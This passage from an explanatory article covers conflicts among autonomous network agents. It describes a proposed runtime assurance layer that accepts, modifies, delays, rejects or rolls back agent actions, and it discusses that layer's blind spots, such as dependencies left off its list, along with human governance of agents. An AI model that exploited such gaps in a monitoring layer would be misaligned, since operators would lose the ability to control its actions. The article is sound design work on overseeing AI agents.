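Locks, shared caps and priorities all need a coordinator, which adds a point of failure. If every change requires permission from a central program that works 99.9% of the time, agents cannot make repairs for almost nine hours a year. Those hours may coincide with a network outage, because the coordinator depends on the same network.

Backup copies of a program help if one machine fails, but a fault in the program can stop every copy at once, as it did with Amazon's three Enactors.

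When the coordinator stops responding, the damage depends largely on what the agents do next. Leaving existing settings in place is often the safest default, and it worked for Amazon's DNS records. Agents could also keep permission to make a few small local repairs, such as restarting one failed function. Allowing every agent to act freely would remove the protection against conflicts just when the network is under stress.

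An operator can also give each region or domain its own coordinator, which limits the effect of a failure and reduces the work of checking for conflicts. Twenty agents form 190 pairs that might conflict, but if the agents are split into four groups of five, only 40 of those pairs are within a group. The other 150 cross group boundaries, so the coordinators must still exchange information about shared resources.

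In fully distributed coordination, agents settle conflicts among themselves, so no central program's failure can stop them all. However, the agents need a common format, and each must describe its needs honestly. Negotiation also takes time. If each exchange takes 20 milliseconds, ten take 200 milliseconds, which is acceptable for an rApp but too long for an xApp that must act every 100 milliseconds.

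Belter and Głąbowski would use both approaches. When time is short, a central layer resolves the conflict alone. Otherwise, it notifies the agents and lets them propose changes before a deadline.

### Runtime assurance

Belter and Głąbowski proposed this central layer in September 2026 as part of runtime assurance, which would check agents' decisions continuously while the network runs. Runtime assurance comes from safety-critical systems, where a simple, trusted controller takes over if a more advanced one might do something unsafe.

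Each decision would consist of an action, the assumptions that make it safe, and the resources or other agents on which it depends. For example, an energy agent plans to switch off a carrier, one of the radio channels that a site uses. It assumes that demand will stay low, the remaining capacity is sufficient, and no other agent needs the carrier. Before it acts, another agent predicts a rise in traffic. The assurance layer detects that the assumptions no longer hold and changes the action from switching the carrier off to lowering its power.

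The layer can accept, modify, delay or reject an action, or roll it back if the agent has already carried it out. The choice depends on the operator's policies, how important the service is, how urgent each action is, how much damage the action could do and whether it can be reversed.

A second check just before the change would have caught the outdated plan that started the Amazon outage. Digital twins, by contrast, predict what an action would do but do not decide whether an agent may take it.

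A learned controller or language model may be unable to state its assumptions reliably. Belter and Głąbowski therefore combine limits set by the operator, a copy of the network's state when the agent decided, methods that estimate which inputs mattered, and the agent's past results. If this information is incomplete, the layer initially accepts the decision only while the relevant conditions stay the same. Conditions in a busy network change constantly, so this rule could block many useful actions, including repairs during an outage.

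The check also has to fit into the control loop:

time for assurance ≤ total time − time to decide − time to apply the change.

If an xApp has 100 milliseconds, takes 60 to decide and needs 15 to apply the change, 25 remain for the conflict check. Belter and Głąbowski propose running simple tests before the action and deeper analysis afterward. If time runs out during a conflict, the layer rejects the lower-priority action.

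The proposal has no experimental results yet, so its speed and its effect on outages are unknown. It also relies on a list of dependencies, and an influence missing from that list would go unchecked. The layer could fail like any other central coordinator, although dividing it by domain would limit the damage.

### Who has the final say

Software can apply a priority, but someone has to decide whether coverage matters more than saving energy, or whether one customer's service may suffer to protect another's. Belter and Głąbowski leave open what to do when two agents are equally important or when their goals can't be measured on the same scale.

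Operators have so far described only broad preferences for handling conflicts between agents. Telstra wants to keep business agents from overriding network agents, which amounts to a fixed priority at the highest level. China Mobile has a management layer where conflicts between its technical domains can be settled.

Nokia and Samsung executives have suggested keeping governance with people and confining agents to narrow actions. Companies also need to agree on who may stop an agent when a failure spreads from one company's network to another's. A mobile operator cannot switch off its cloud provider's failover, so their contract has to list who can and how to reach them when the network is down.
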